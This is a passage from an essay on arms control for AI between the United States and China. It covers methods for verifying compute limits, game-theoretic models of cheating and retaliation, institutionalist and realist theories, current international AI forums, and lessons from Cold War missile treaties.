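A cheat will choose whichever of these is easiest to get around. If a regime would catch 90% of violations of the first three kinds but only 30% of hidden data centres, it would catch only about 30% of cheats.

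Each method of checking also exposes something besides compliance.

| Method | What it can show | What else it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring chips and data centres | How much computing power a country has | Targets for missiles or sabotage |
| Inspectors, cameras and guarded gates | Whether anyone has moved or altered chips | Hardware, layout and security arrangements |
| Security features built into chips | Which programs the chips ran | Models and data, if someone breaks the protection |
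| Devices that intercept traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | The same models and data |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | How heavily a country uses its chips, and when |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Anything else that staff know |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can find | Whatever else they find |

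Declaring the locations of data centres is probably the least harmful of these. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases, despite the risk. Declaring what the chips are doing is far more sensitive, because a full account would include the models and the methods used to train them.

Much of the physical checking has precedents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes jointly monitored gates through which all chips would enter and leave a data centre, a method borrowed from the START missile treaty, and estimates that states could set them up in under two years. Cameras inside would show whether anyone had removed or modified the chips. To protect trade secrets, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes confining inspectors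 to the largest clusters and letting them examine only randomly chosen racks. These limits on access resemble those in the 1987 missile treaty and make inspection safer for the same reason. But the cameras couldn't show what the chips were computing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes blunter controls on how chips are used. Its draft treaty would allow a technical body to restrict how fast chips exchange data. Training a large model requires a great deal of such exchange, so the restriction would help separate training from running a finished model. If the body still could not be sure what some chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. A switched-off chip exposes hardly any secrets, but the economic cost is high because the chip does no work.

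A more ambitious idea is to replace human inspectors with a computer program. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that human inspectors remember what they see, while both sides can examine a program in advance to make sure it reveals only the agreed result. Some recent AI chips support a version of this, known as confidential computing. One side supplies an encrypted model and the other supplies encrypted tests. The hardware lets only the agreed program read them, and the program reports a result, such as whether the model passed. Keeping the tests secret also matters because a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated an exchange of this kind.

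In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would raise the ceiling, as the sensor at the missile plant did. If it worked perfectly, there would be no ceiling, and a deal would always be possible.

Harack thinks that confidential computing is good enough for ordinary commercial models but that it would be foolhardy to bet on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Beijing would also have to trust chips that American companies designed, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with this method. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides guard. A country would run its computations at home on hardware that produced a kind of digital fingerprint of the data. It would later bring the data to the neutral site, where the fingerprint would show whether they were the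 originals and the other side would run its tests. This depends on neither side having tampered with the site. Coe and Vaynman note that a trusted third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security, but the inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a party and did not remove it.

Secrecy also matters differently to the United States and China. During the Cold War, the more open United States usually wanted inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them, because Americans had less left to reveal. Chinese officials may resist inspections for similar reasons. But if the most valuable secrets are the models themselves, the country with the better models has more to lose from a leak, so American companies may be at least as reluctant as the Chinese government.

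### Are missiles easier to verify?

People often say that AI is harder to verify than missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, but that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm.

The missile treaties verified less than this comparison suggests. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), agreements between Washington and Moscow focused on verifying the dismantling of missiles and bombers rather than warheads. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not count warheads in storage. The superpowers checked the large, visible equipment that a state needs to use its warheads. For AI, the equivalent is the data centre, and predicting a model's behaviour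 is harder than anything the missile inspectors attempted.

A very large data centre may be no harder to find than a missile, and its size and power use probably make it easier to find than a missile on a mobile launcher. Smaller sites are harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that chips, unlike nuclear material, don't give off radiation that border guards can detect. A state could smuggle chips and spread them over many buildings.

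Once inspectors have found the missile or data centre, compliance is clearly harder to check for AI. A missile of a banned type is a violation wherever it stands, but a data centre may serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. A leak would also do more damage, because a spy who copies a model has the model itself and doesn't still have to build it, as he would after photographing a missile.

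The amount of monitoring an agreement needs also depends on how much a single violation would change. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden weapon changes much less when a hundred are allowed. If a single secret training run could give a country a decisive lead, a training cap is more like a limit of zero and would need closer monitoring.

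Limits on AI also get harder to verify over time. Chips improve and developers find more efficient methods, so a given model needs less hardware every year. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to gain time to prepare defences.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how much time a leading state would have to respond if its rival cheated. In his model, two countries pause AI development when one is six months ahead, while the stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of both sides complying, it would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power to cheat with. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and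 eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause.

| Assumption | How long both sides can sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |

The numbers are illustrative, and Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the secrets it exposes. Counting the secrets would presumably shorten the pause, since the floor would be rising towards a fixed ceiling. An agreement that also limited chip production would slow the rise, but inspectors would then have to visit chip factories, which also contain secrets.

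AI is harder to verify than missiles when the rule concerns what a computer is doing, but not obviously harder when it concerns how many large data centres a country has. A government that accepted declarations and chip counts but refused to let anyone examine its models would behave much as Coe and Vaynman predict. Its refusal would be poor evidence that it meant to cheat, as the United States should have realised with Iraq.

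### Research that rivals could share

Many of these methods do not yet exist in a form that either government should trust. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, but that a state could probably get around the technical methods unless much more research is done. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also find that the methods vary in maturity and discuss how the two countries might develop ones that both would trust. If only one side builds the instruments, the other has good reason to suspect them, but joint research could help a rival.

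*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research. It assesses whether cooperation in each could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw.

Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, are among the riskier areas for cooperation, partly because techniques for drawing out hidden abilities can also improve models. Asking models to "think step by step" began as one such technique and is now part of how some systems work. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks may also reveal what a government knows about attack and defence. Tests for bias or false statements carry much less risk.

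Shared infrastructure, such as software tools or a common computing cluster, is also difficult. A cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train dangerous models, and each partner could tamper with it. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in either area, and they think some testing software is fairly harmless.

They judge verification research to be safer. It is usually meant to confirm a claim that one side has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used, and a method for doing this is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. The risks are that engineers may have to discuss the details of sensitive chips, and that one side may build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Developing the tools in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second risk. However, a government can help design an inspection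 system without ever allowing it in its own data centres, so successful research would not show that the conflict between transparency and security had been resolved.

The other safer area is protocols, or written procedures and standards. These mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak, although governments sometimes push for standards that favour their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, for example, a common definition of an AI incident, with rules on what information to share and with whom. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 needs something like this. Without it, either government could classify a serious loss of control as a routine fault and report nothing.

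## Institutions: what rules and repeated dealings can change

Under anarchy, no court will punish a government that breaks an agreement, so detecting a violation does little good unless someone else punishes the violator. Institutionalists think the other government can often do this itself by withdrawing its cooperation later. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane builds on this idea to argue that even narrowly selfish governments have reason to create institutions, meaning the principles, rules and procedures that govern their dealings on an issue such as trade.

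### When the threat of retaliation is enough

Cooperation is hard in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual restraint on AI is worth 4 a year to each state and mutual racing is worth 2, while a state that races alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. In any single year, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But suppose each state restrains itself until the other races, and then races forever. A state that cheats now gets 5 this year and 2 in every later year, instead of 4 every year.

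The better choice depends on δ, the value a state puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where T is the payoff from cheating, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. The top of the fraction is what the cheat gains at once. The bottom adds what it then loses in each later year. Here the threshold is 1/3, which most governments would meet. If cheating pays 20, it rises to 16/18, or about 0.89.

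A patient government can still have a low δ if it doubts that the dealings will continue. If it values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and expects a 20% chance each year that a war or a new leader will end the dealings, its δ is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

The formula assumes that the rival responds after a year. The threshold changes a good deal if the response is faster or slower.

| Time before the rival responds | Threshold if cheating pays 5 | Threshold if cheating pays 20 |
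|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| One year | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Three years | 0.69 | 0.96 |

With a δ of 0.76 and a payoff of 20 for cheating, the government would keep an agreement if its rival would respond within three months, but not if the response took a year. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, includes a similar delay in his model and also finds that agreements are easier to enforce when states detect and answer violations quickly.

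Retaliation can be temporary. The political scientist Robert Axelrod found that "tit for tat" does well in a variety of situations. A state using it starts by cooperating and then copies its rival's last move. But the rival has to believe that the state will retaliate, because, as Keohane points out, a player may benefit from bullying an opponent who won't.

### Would an AI lead end the contest?

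The threat of later punishment is empty if cheating wins a lead so large that the loser can no longer punish the cheater. Suppose a year of secret racing has a probability q of winning such a lead, worth V a year. If the attempt fails, both sides race forever and get 2 a year. With cheating worth 5 in the first year, the threshold for δ becomes 1/(3 − q(V − 2)).

| Chance that cheating is decisive | Threshold if the lead is worth 5 a year | Threshold if the lead is worth 20 a year |
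|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.42 | None is high enough |
| 70% | None is high enough | None is high enough |

When no discount factor (δ) is high enough to sustain cooperation, making governments more patient does not help, because a more patient state also puts more weight on the future years it could spend in the lead.

Most leads in AI are probably not of this kind. A country with a better model can earn more or design better weapons, but its rival can still build up its own forces, restrict exports and leave other agreements. Nuclear weapons make it especially hard to take away the loser's ability to respond, and Fearon later doubted that artificial general intelligence could undo nuclear deterrence. A lead would end the contest only if it let its owner disarm the rival, or if the owner's systems could improve themselves so quickly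 that the rival could never catch up. The second possibility is harder to dismiss, but the leading country would still face a rival with nuclear weapons.

Governments act on their own estimates of q, and the table shows how much those estimates matter. If a permanent lead is worth 20 a year, a government that puts q at 5% can easily be deterred from cheating, while one that puts it at 20% cannot. The value of 20 should also account for the risk that the winner loses control of the system.

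An institution might be able to lower q. If a violation takes several steps, such as buying chips, building a data centre and training a model, and inspectors are likely to notice each one, a cheat is less likely to gain a decisive lead before its rival responds.

### What an institution would add

Governments can retaliate against each other without any institution. Keohane argues that they might still want one because, like buyers and sellers, they can miss deals that would suit both sides. He uses the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less than a good one is worth, and owners of good cars may refuse to sell. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make the sale possible. A government that sincerely promises to limit its AI models is like the owner of a good car, because its rival discounts the promise in case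 it is a lie.

Institutions can reduce this problem by providing information that all members can use. An AI institution's secretariat might collect incident reports and estimates of what each country's models could do, then send them to every member at the same time. Keohane also values regular contact between working-level officials, which helps each government predict what the others will do. He thinks open governments have an advantage here. American officials complain that their government leaks "like a sieve", and those leaks let foreigners check American promises. Beijing's secrecy makes its promises harder to believe. Washington has a milder version of the same problem with AI, since private companies hold much of the information foreigners would want.

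Reciprocity works better when both sides agree on what they are reciprocating. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, a country could justifiably retaliate against discrimination that the agreement forbade. An AI institution could similarly define a violation of a training cap and list permitted responses, such as withholding test results or exceeding the cap by the same amount. Each side would then be less likely to treat a permitted response as a new violation and retaliate against it. The members would still have to impose the penalties themselves.

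Rules also affect a government's reputation by setting a standard for judging its conduct. For example, a government can be faulted for reporting an incident late only if there is an agreed deadline. An AI institution could publish how promptly each member reported and whether its declarations of computing power were accurate. A government that wanted further agreements would then have a reason to keep a good record, though one that expected AI to settle the rivalry within a few years would care much less.

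Linking issues can make punishment more severe. In *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, Jenny gives the example of two states that link arms reductions to trade, so that a state that breaks its arms promise faces higher tariffs. Suppose a state gains 20 from cheating on an AI cap but would then lose trade worth 10 a year. Mutual racing is then worth −8 to that state, and the threshold for δ falls from 0.89 to 16/28, or 0.57.

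Linkage also makes it easier to compensate a government that gains less from a deal. But Keohane points out that each trade-off between issues leaves a loser inside the government. If Washington relaxed its controls on chip exports in return for Chinese inspections, officials responsible for the controls would lose something they cared about so that other officials could gain. Such trades are easier when one institution covers both issues, because governments then tend to put the same department in charge of both. An AI institution that dealt only with safety research would give governments little to trade.

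The last of these mechanisms is that institutions make further deals easier. Once governments have agreed on definitions, procedures and a place to meet, they do not have to negotiate them again for each new problem. Keohane expects this to be most valuable where many issues are closely connected, since separate agreements would otherwise interfere with one another. AI is such a case, because a rule about chips affects trade, military planning and safety research. AI also changes quickly, so a treaty would soon be out of date if governments had to renegotiate it for every new kind of model. An institution could let technical staff propose new thresholds under rules that members had already accepted.

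These savings help explain why governments may keep rules they dislike. Keohane uses the term "myopic self-interest" for what a government would choose if it considered only one issue. The United States might gain from breaking a particular AI rule but lose more if the institution collapsed and could not easily be replaced. Governments that want to avoid an open violation may still get around the rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials often persuaded foreign exporters to limit their sales "voluntarily", since import quotas would have broken GATT rules more openly. AI companies could respond to a training cap by building many models just below it.

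Some of the countries most eager to join an AI institution may have little to contribute. Keohane notes that weak states have more reason than strong ones to join schemes for sharing research, but less reason to spend money on research themselves. He adds that such schemes fail without the strong states. He cites evidence that commercial interests and national rivalries blocked much of the joint energy research planned through the International Energy Agency. Most countries would like access to American and Chinese work on AI, but have few secrets to offer in exchange.

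Keohane warns that governments may never create an institution that would benefit them all, and that an existing institution may have arisen for reasons unrelated to the job it now does. Institutions are also easier to maintain than to start, because the secrecy and mistrust that make them useful also obstruct the first agreement. He thinks starting one may require a dominant state or a sudden crisis. Neither the United States nor China dominates the other, and an AI accident bad enough to serve as the crisis would itself do serious harm.

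### The false promise and the reply

Mearsheimer defines an institution as a set of rules about how states should cooperate and compete. He and Keohane agree that states must choose to obey the rules they have made, but disagree about whether those rules change what states do. Mearsheimer thinks institutions mainly reflect the distribution of power and the calculations of the great powers, so they "matter only on the margins". On this view, if an AI treaty worked, it would be because Washington and Beijing already wanted what it required.

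In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) reply partly by pointing to Mearsheimer's earlier predictions. In 1990 he had written that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. Five years later both were taking in new members. Keohane and Martin also ask why major governments would spend so much money and prestige on institutions if institutions did not matter. Mearsheimer answers that American policymakers dislike realism and find institutionalist ideas more congenial. This is an odd answer for a realist, because it supposes that powerful states waste resources on ideas their policymakers happen to like.

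The spending proves less than Keohane and Martin suggest, because a great power might pay for an institution as a convenient way to use power it already has. Their argument about NATO is better. Mearsheimer accepts that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but he credits the balance of power behind it. Keohane and Martin answer that institutions depend on power and interests but cannot be fully explained by them. If two rivalries had the same balance of power and the same interests, and only one had an institution, they would expect the outcomes to differ. This is a sensible way to put the question, though rivalries are rarely so alike.

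Mearsheimer also thought institutionalism applied mainly to economics. Keohane and Martin reject this, and quote an earlier essay in which Keohane and Axelrod said that one framework could explain both economic and military cooperation. Realists expect frightened states to plan for the worst, but Keohane and Martin argue that better information can make this unnecessary. If American officials assume that China has a secret data centre, they may speed up their own programme. If inspectors can show that there is none, both countries are better off.

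Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections raises a serious difficulty for this argument. A government loses little by publishing its tariffs, but an institution cannot share information about data centres that its members dare not provide. Keohane and Martin seem right that their theory can apply to military affairs too, though it becomes less useful as the information needed to enforce a deal becomes more dangerous to reveal.

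Keohane and Martin make a stronger case about relative gains. They suggest that if a government worries that its rival will gain more from a deal, an institution could report how the gains were being divided and help keep them even over time, for example by disclosing military spending. An AI institution could track how much computing power each side had added since signing and adjust their limits if the gap widened. That would address Grieco's objection, as long as both governments trusted the count.

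### A long future makes bargaining harder

Repeated dealings have a drawback that the formula for δ leaves out. Two states can usually choose among several agreements, and they disagree about which is best. Fearon argues that almost every attempt at cooperation therefore begins with bargaining over the terms, and only then becomes a problem of enforcement.

His model has two stages. Both states prefer either of two deals to none, but each prefers a different one. In the first stage, each holds out for its preferred deal, forgoing the benefits of an agreement, until one gives in. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal. If they care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to enforce. But they also hold out for longer, because each puts more weight on the future benefits of getting its preferred deal and minds the delay less.

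In one of Fearon's examples, the states discount the future by 10% a year, and each loses five times as much per year from having no agreement as the yearly difference between the two deals is worth. Even in the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. By his formula, if they discounted the future by only 5% a year, the chance of agreeing within a year would fall to 39%, and the average delay would rise to two years.

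The delay can grow when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each may hold out to show that it can manage without one. Fearon admits that allowing only two deals is restrictive. If states can compromise between the two, they may settle sooner, though long delays remain possible.

Fearon argues that this may help explain the early Cold War arms competition, and he finds similar standoffs in trade talks. In the GATT's Kennedy Round, governments made their key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, two rounds later, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Governments fought over the terms because they expected the resulting rules to bind them.

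Fearon uses the same distinction to criticise the evidence for relative gains. A government that bargains hard for a larger share may simply want more for itself. To support Grieco's theory, the evidence would have to show that the government feared its partner would use the extra gain for threats or extortion. Fearon finds little sign of this in Grieco's cases of trade talks between the United States and Europe. Washington and Beijing do have military reasons to worry about each other's gains, but a stalemate between them over AI would not by itself show that these worries caused it.

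Washington would probably favour a freeze on AI at present levels, while Beijing would probably favour a higher common ceiling. If each government expects the agreement to last for decades, it has good reason to hold out for the version it prefers. It would have less reason to hold out over a two-year agreement, and Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will last only a limited time. But a short agreement would also give each side less to lose by cheating as the end approached. Officials who expect AI to transform the balance of power very soon are in a similar position, since they have little time to bargain or to punish cheating afterwards.

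An institution might shorten the bargaining by making one option stand out, which Keohane and Martin call a "constructed focal point". If a technical body that both governments respected proposed a particular limit on training, each could accept it without appearing to give in to the other. Such a proposal would work best if its terms were fairly even. In Fearon's model, equally powerful states find lopsided deals harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more to gain by cheating. In the earlier example, if one state's payoff from mutual restraint fell from 4 to 3, its threshold for δ would rise from 1/3 to 2/3.

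Fearon also warns against concluding from such talks that cheating is a minor problem. Governments that expect a deal to be impossible to enforce have no reason to bargain seriously over its terms. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Scholars who study only serious negotiations will therefore miss many of the cases where fear of cheating did the most damage.

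### How far two rivals can disarm

Even a well-enforced agreement has to leave each side able to deter an attack. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attacks and take territory, and also influence how they settle other disputes. The two can save money by limiting their arms together, but if they cut too far, attacking becomes more attractive than keeping the peace. Fearon calls this limit a "war constraint".

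Arming for deterrence makes this constraint tighter. A state that spends heavily on arms gets less out of peace, so it has less to lose by attacking. Its rival then needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the rival as well. Fearon distinguishes this from the usual account of the security dilemma because the wasteful spending does not depend on either state being unsure whether the other wants its territory.

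The constraint would matter most for AI systems that protect a country against attack. A limit that left one side unable to defend its military networks could make both less safe. The two countries have more room to accept limits because their nuclear forces would still deter an invasion if both cut back their military AI. But Fearon's model also suggests why they might keep competing even if neither expects a war. If an AI lead helps a country get its way over trade or Taiwan, giving up that lead would weaken its bargaining position even when its survival is not in doubt.

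### The AI institutions that exist

Governments have created several international forums on AI since 2023, but none resembles the institution that would suit two rivals under Keohane's theory.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. South Korea, France and India hosted later summits in May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. The summits have no power to inspect a laboratory or penalise a government. At the 2025 summit in Paris, China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to.

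The summits did give governments a common summary of research on AI risks, the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Because the report relies mainly on published evidence, a government can support it without revealing what its own laboratories have found.

A network of national AI safety institutes goes further. Its founding members, who first met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They have jointly tested AI models, which requires them to compare methods. In December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. It cannot compel companies to submit models. China was not a founding member, so the sharing has been mostly between friendly governments.

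The United Nations bodies have the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. It scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States against.

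| Forum | Are both the US and China involved? | What governments have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Both attend, but they have not always signed the same statements | Almost nothing, since the statements do not bind them |
| Network of national institutes | The US is a founding member and China is not | Some information about testing methods |
| UN panel and dialogue | Both can take part in the dialogue, but the US opposed the panel | Very little, since the panel cannot demand secret information |

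None of these forums requires the United States and China to show each other unpublished test results, declare their computing power or admit inspectors. This pattern fits Mearsheimer's account quite well, since the United States convened a network of friendly countries and voted against a panel chosen by an assembly in which it has one of 193 votes. It also fits Fearon's expectation that governments will sign vague statements when they cannot enforce anything stronger.

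These forums are poor evidence against Keohane, however, because they lack most of what he thinks makes institutions work. Members have few clear obligations they could build a reputation by keeping, and little they can withdraw from a government that behaves badly. Keohane's claim that institutions grow out of earlier ones is more relevant here. If American and Chinese officials used definitions from these forums to decide which accidents to report through their own incident channel, the forums would have made a further deal easier to reach.

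## Leaders and diplomacy: whether individuals change what states agree to

Whether American and Chinese officials would honestly apply a shared definition of an AI accident may depend on who the officials are. Realism and institutionalism mostly leave out individual officials because they explain a government's choices by its position.

People who think individuals matter may be making any of four claims. Leaders may read the same situation differently. Two leaders may come to trust each other by meeting. Domestic politics may decide which deals survive, since the Senate may approve a treaty under one president that it would have rejected under another. Or experts and new ideas may change what a state wants. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a president who distrusts China as much as his predecessor did may still find it easier to win Senate approval for a treaty.

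Much of the evidence comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### Different readings of the same situation

In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton contrast two American presidents' views on limited nuclear strikes. Eisenhower concluded in the 1950s that plans for such a strike would tempt leaders to use them and risk escalation. Carter accepted the opposite view from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that having only one all-out plan made nuclear war more likely. But the two presidents faced very different Soviet arsenals, which may explain part of the contrast.

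Mikhail Gorbachev is a better test, because in March 1985 he inherited his predecessor's arsenal, economy and adversary. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue that he saw the superpowers as caught in a spiral of fear. He accepted that NATO had good reason to worry about Soviet forces in Europe, which were set up for attack. Before he met Ronald Reagan at Reykjavik in 1986, he told colleagues that the Americans would never agree to anything that weakened their security. Reagan, who had expected the new Soviet leader to be "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals", was slower to change his mind.

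How a leader judges the rival matters most when the choice is close. In the earlier trust dilemma, if the threshold for restraint is 2/3, a president who puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 60% races and one who puts it at 70% does not. If the threshold is 8/9, both race. If everyone in Washington believed that an AI lead would be decisive, it would matter less who was president.

### Trust between leaders

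Wheeler and colleagues think a state accepts intrusive inspection only if it already trusts the other side to some extent, because inspection leaves it open to harm. This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why inspections are dangerous, but adds that a leader's opinion of his counterpart affects how much danger he will accept. Another common view is that verification replaces trust, so the less two states trust each other, the more they inspect. The Obama administration defended its 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in this way. Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", which suggests that a treaty needs both.

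Gorbachev's opinion began to change at the Geneva summit of November 1985, where he and Reagan each pledged not to seek military superiority. Soon afterwards the Soviet official Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary that the military confrontation had not changed, but that he could see a turning point in relations. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that personal trust was necessary but not sufficient for the INF Treaty.

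The claim that trust was necessary for the treaty is hard to establish, because the main sign of trust in this account is a leader's willingness to accept vulnerability. If signing an intrusive treaty proves that a leader trusts his rival, trust can't also explain why he signed. The diary and the Geneva transcripts are better evidence because they predate the treaty. They show that confidence was growing, but not that the talks would have failed without it.

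The negotiators also reduced how much trust the treaty required. Woodworth (2019) writes that the Soviets insisted on equal treatment, so Americans inspected the missile plant in Votkinsk and Soviets inspected one in Magna, Utah. A leader needs less trust to accept inspectors at one plant than to let them go anywhere.

A leader may also believe his counterpart is sincere but doubt that he can carry out the agreement. Suppose Beijing is 95% sure that an American president means to keep an AI cap, but only 70% sure that he can get Congress, the companies and his successor to keep it. The chance that the cap holds is then 66.5%, just below the 2/3 threshold. Any rapport between Trump and Xi can raise only the first figure.

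The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) considers it a fallacy that the arms control process will by itself improve political relations. The INF Treaty is a weak counterexample, since relations had begun to improve two years before the signing.

### Getting a deal approved at home

There is an old idea that only Richard Nixon could have gone to China, because nobody could accuse such a firm anti-communist of being soft. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium*, ask what it would have cost somebody else. In their model of arms control, a politician's utility is

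U = (1 − m) + g × m/(m + n)

where m is the share of its resources that the politician's state spends on arms, n is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values international gains compared with spending at home. Hawks have a high g.

Suppose both states spend 20% and a treaty would cut both to 10%. If the rival cheats, it stays at 20%.

| | No treaty | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
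|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.5) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Hawk (g = 1) | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.23 |

A dovish president prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, while a hawkish president prefers it only if the rival complies. So when a hawkish president who has seen the intelligence asks for ratification, a senator who has not seen it can infer that the rival will probably comply. The senator can't infer this from the same request by a dovish president.

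A dovish president needs a hawkish expert in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, and the expert can demand something in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover. Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of treaties on long-range nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | President | Senate vote | Main price of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon | 88–2 | Weapons programmes that the administration wanted anyway |
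| SALT II (1979) | Carter | None | A rise in defence spending of about 4% instead of 3% |
| SORT (2002) | George W. Bush | Nobody against | Almost nothing |
| New START (2010) | Obama | 71–26 | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons |

Carter came closer to getting his arms control treaty ratified than people remember. Senator Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom other senators followed on defence, wanted defence spending to increase by 4 to 5%, and Carter conceded about 4% in December 1979. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter withdrew the treaty. Bush's treaty contained no new inspections, and Senator John Kerry called it flimsy, but it passed easily. Obama's treaty was fairly similar and had a new inspection system, yet he had to make large concessions to get it ratified.

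These comparisons are suggestive, but other conditions also differed. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and the Senate had become more partisan by 2010. Kreps and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether a senator distrusts the rival or wants the president to fail. Of the treaties with Moscow since 1945 that they list, the Senate eventually approved all nine that Republican presidents signed and four of the six that Democrats signed, a difference that is not statistically significant.

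In their model, hawks find it easier to get cuts approved but want smaller ones, so the model does not imply that hawks are the best hope for an AI treaty. Trump could probably win approval for a limit on AI more easily than a dovish president, but he is less likely to propose one because he wants to keep the American lead.

A dovish leader might have to win support for a limit on AI by spending more on military AI that the limit does not cover. Moscow does not seem to have objected when Carter and Obama increased weapons spending to win support for arms control. Beijing would have more reason to object, because chips bought for a permitted military purpose could also train a forbidden model, whereas a new bomber does not help anyone build banned missiles.

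### Experts and ideas

Realists can easily accept that experts can change a government's beliefs about how to be safe, because the government still wants to be safe. Soviet war plans, for example, assumed that armies could advance 150 kilometres a day. Savranskaya and Blanton report that studies by a think tank of the Soviet General Staff in 1968 and 1972 found that armies could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The planners could not say this officially, because Communist Party doctrine required every war to end in victory. More than a decade passed before Gorbachev based a new arms control policy on this thinking.

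In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who met Western colleagues helped persuade their leaders to accept restraints on nuclear weapons. In a centralised state, few such people reach the leader, but those who do can change policy quickly. If this holds for China, one AI scientist whom Xi trusts might do more to change policy than an open letter signed by a hundred.

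Constructivists make the larger claim that ideas can change a state's interests. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, accepts that states now live in a self-help world but denies that anarchy caused this. Anarchy permits war because nothing prevents it, but a state's reason to attack has to come from something else, such as domestic politics or how two states have treated each other. States that keep treating each other as threats learn to see themselves as rivals, and their interests follow from that. Wendt argues that institutionalists concede too much to realism by taking interests as given and asking only how institutions change behaviour.

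His best evidence is that states react differently to the same weapons depending on who has them. British missiles do not worry Americans as Soviet ones did, though Britain could destroy American cities. By the same reasoning, a British laboratory that trained a dangerously capable model would alarm Washington much less than a Chinese one, even if the models were identical.

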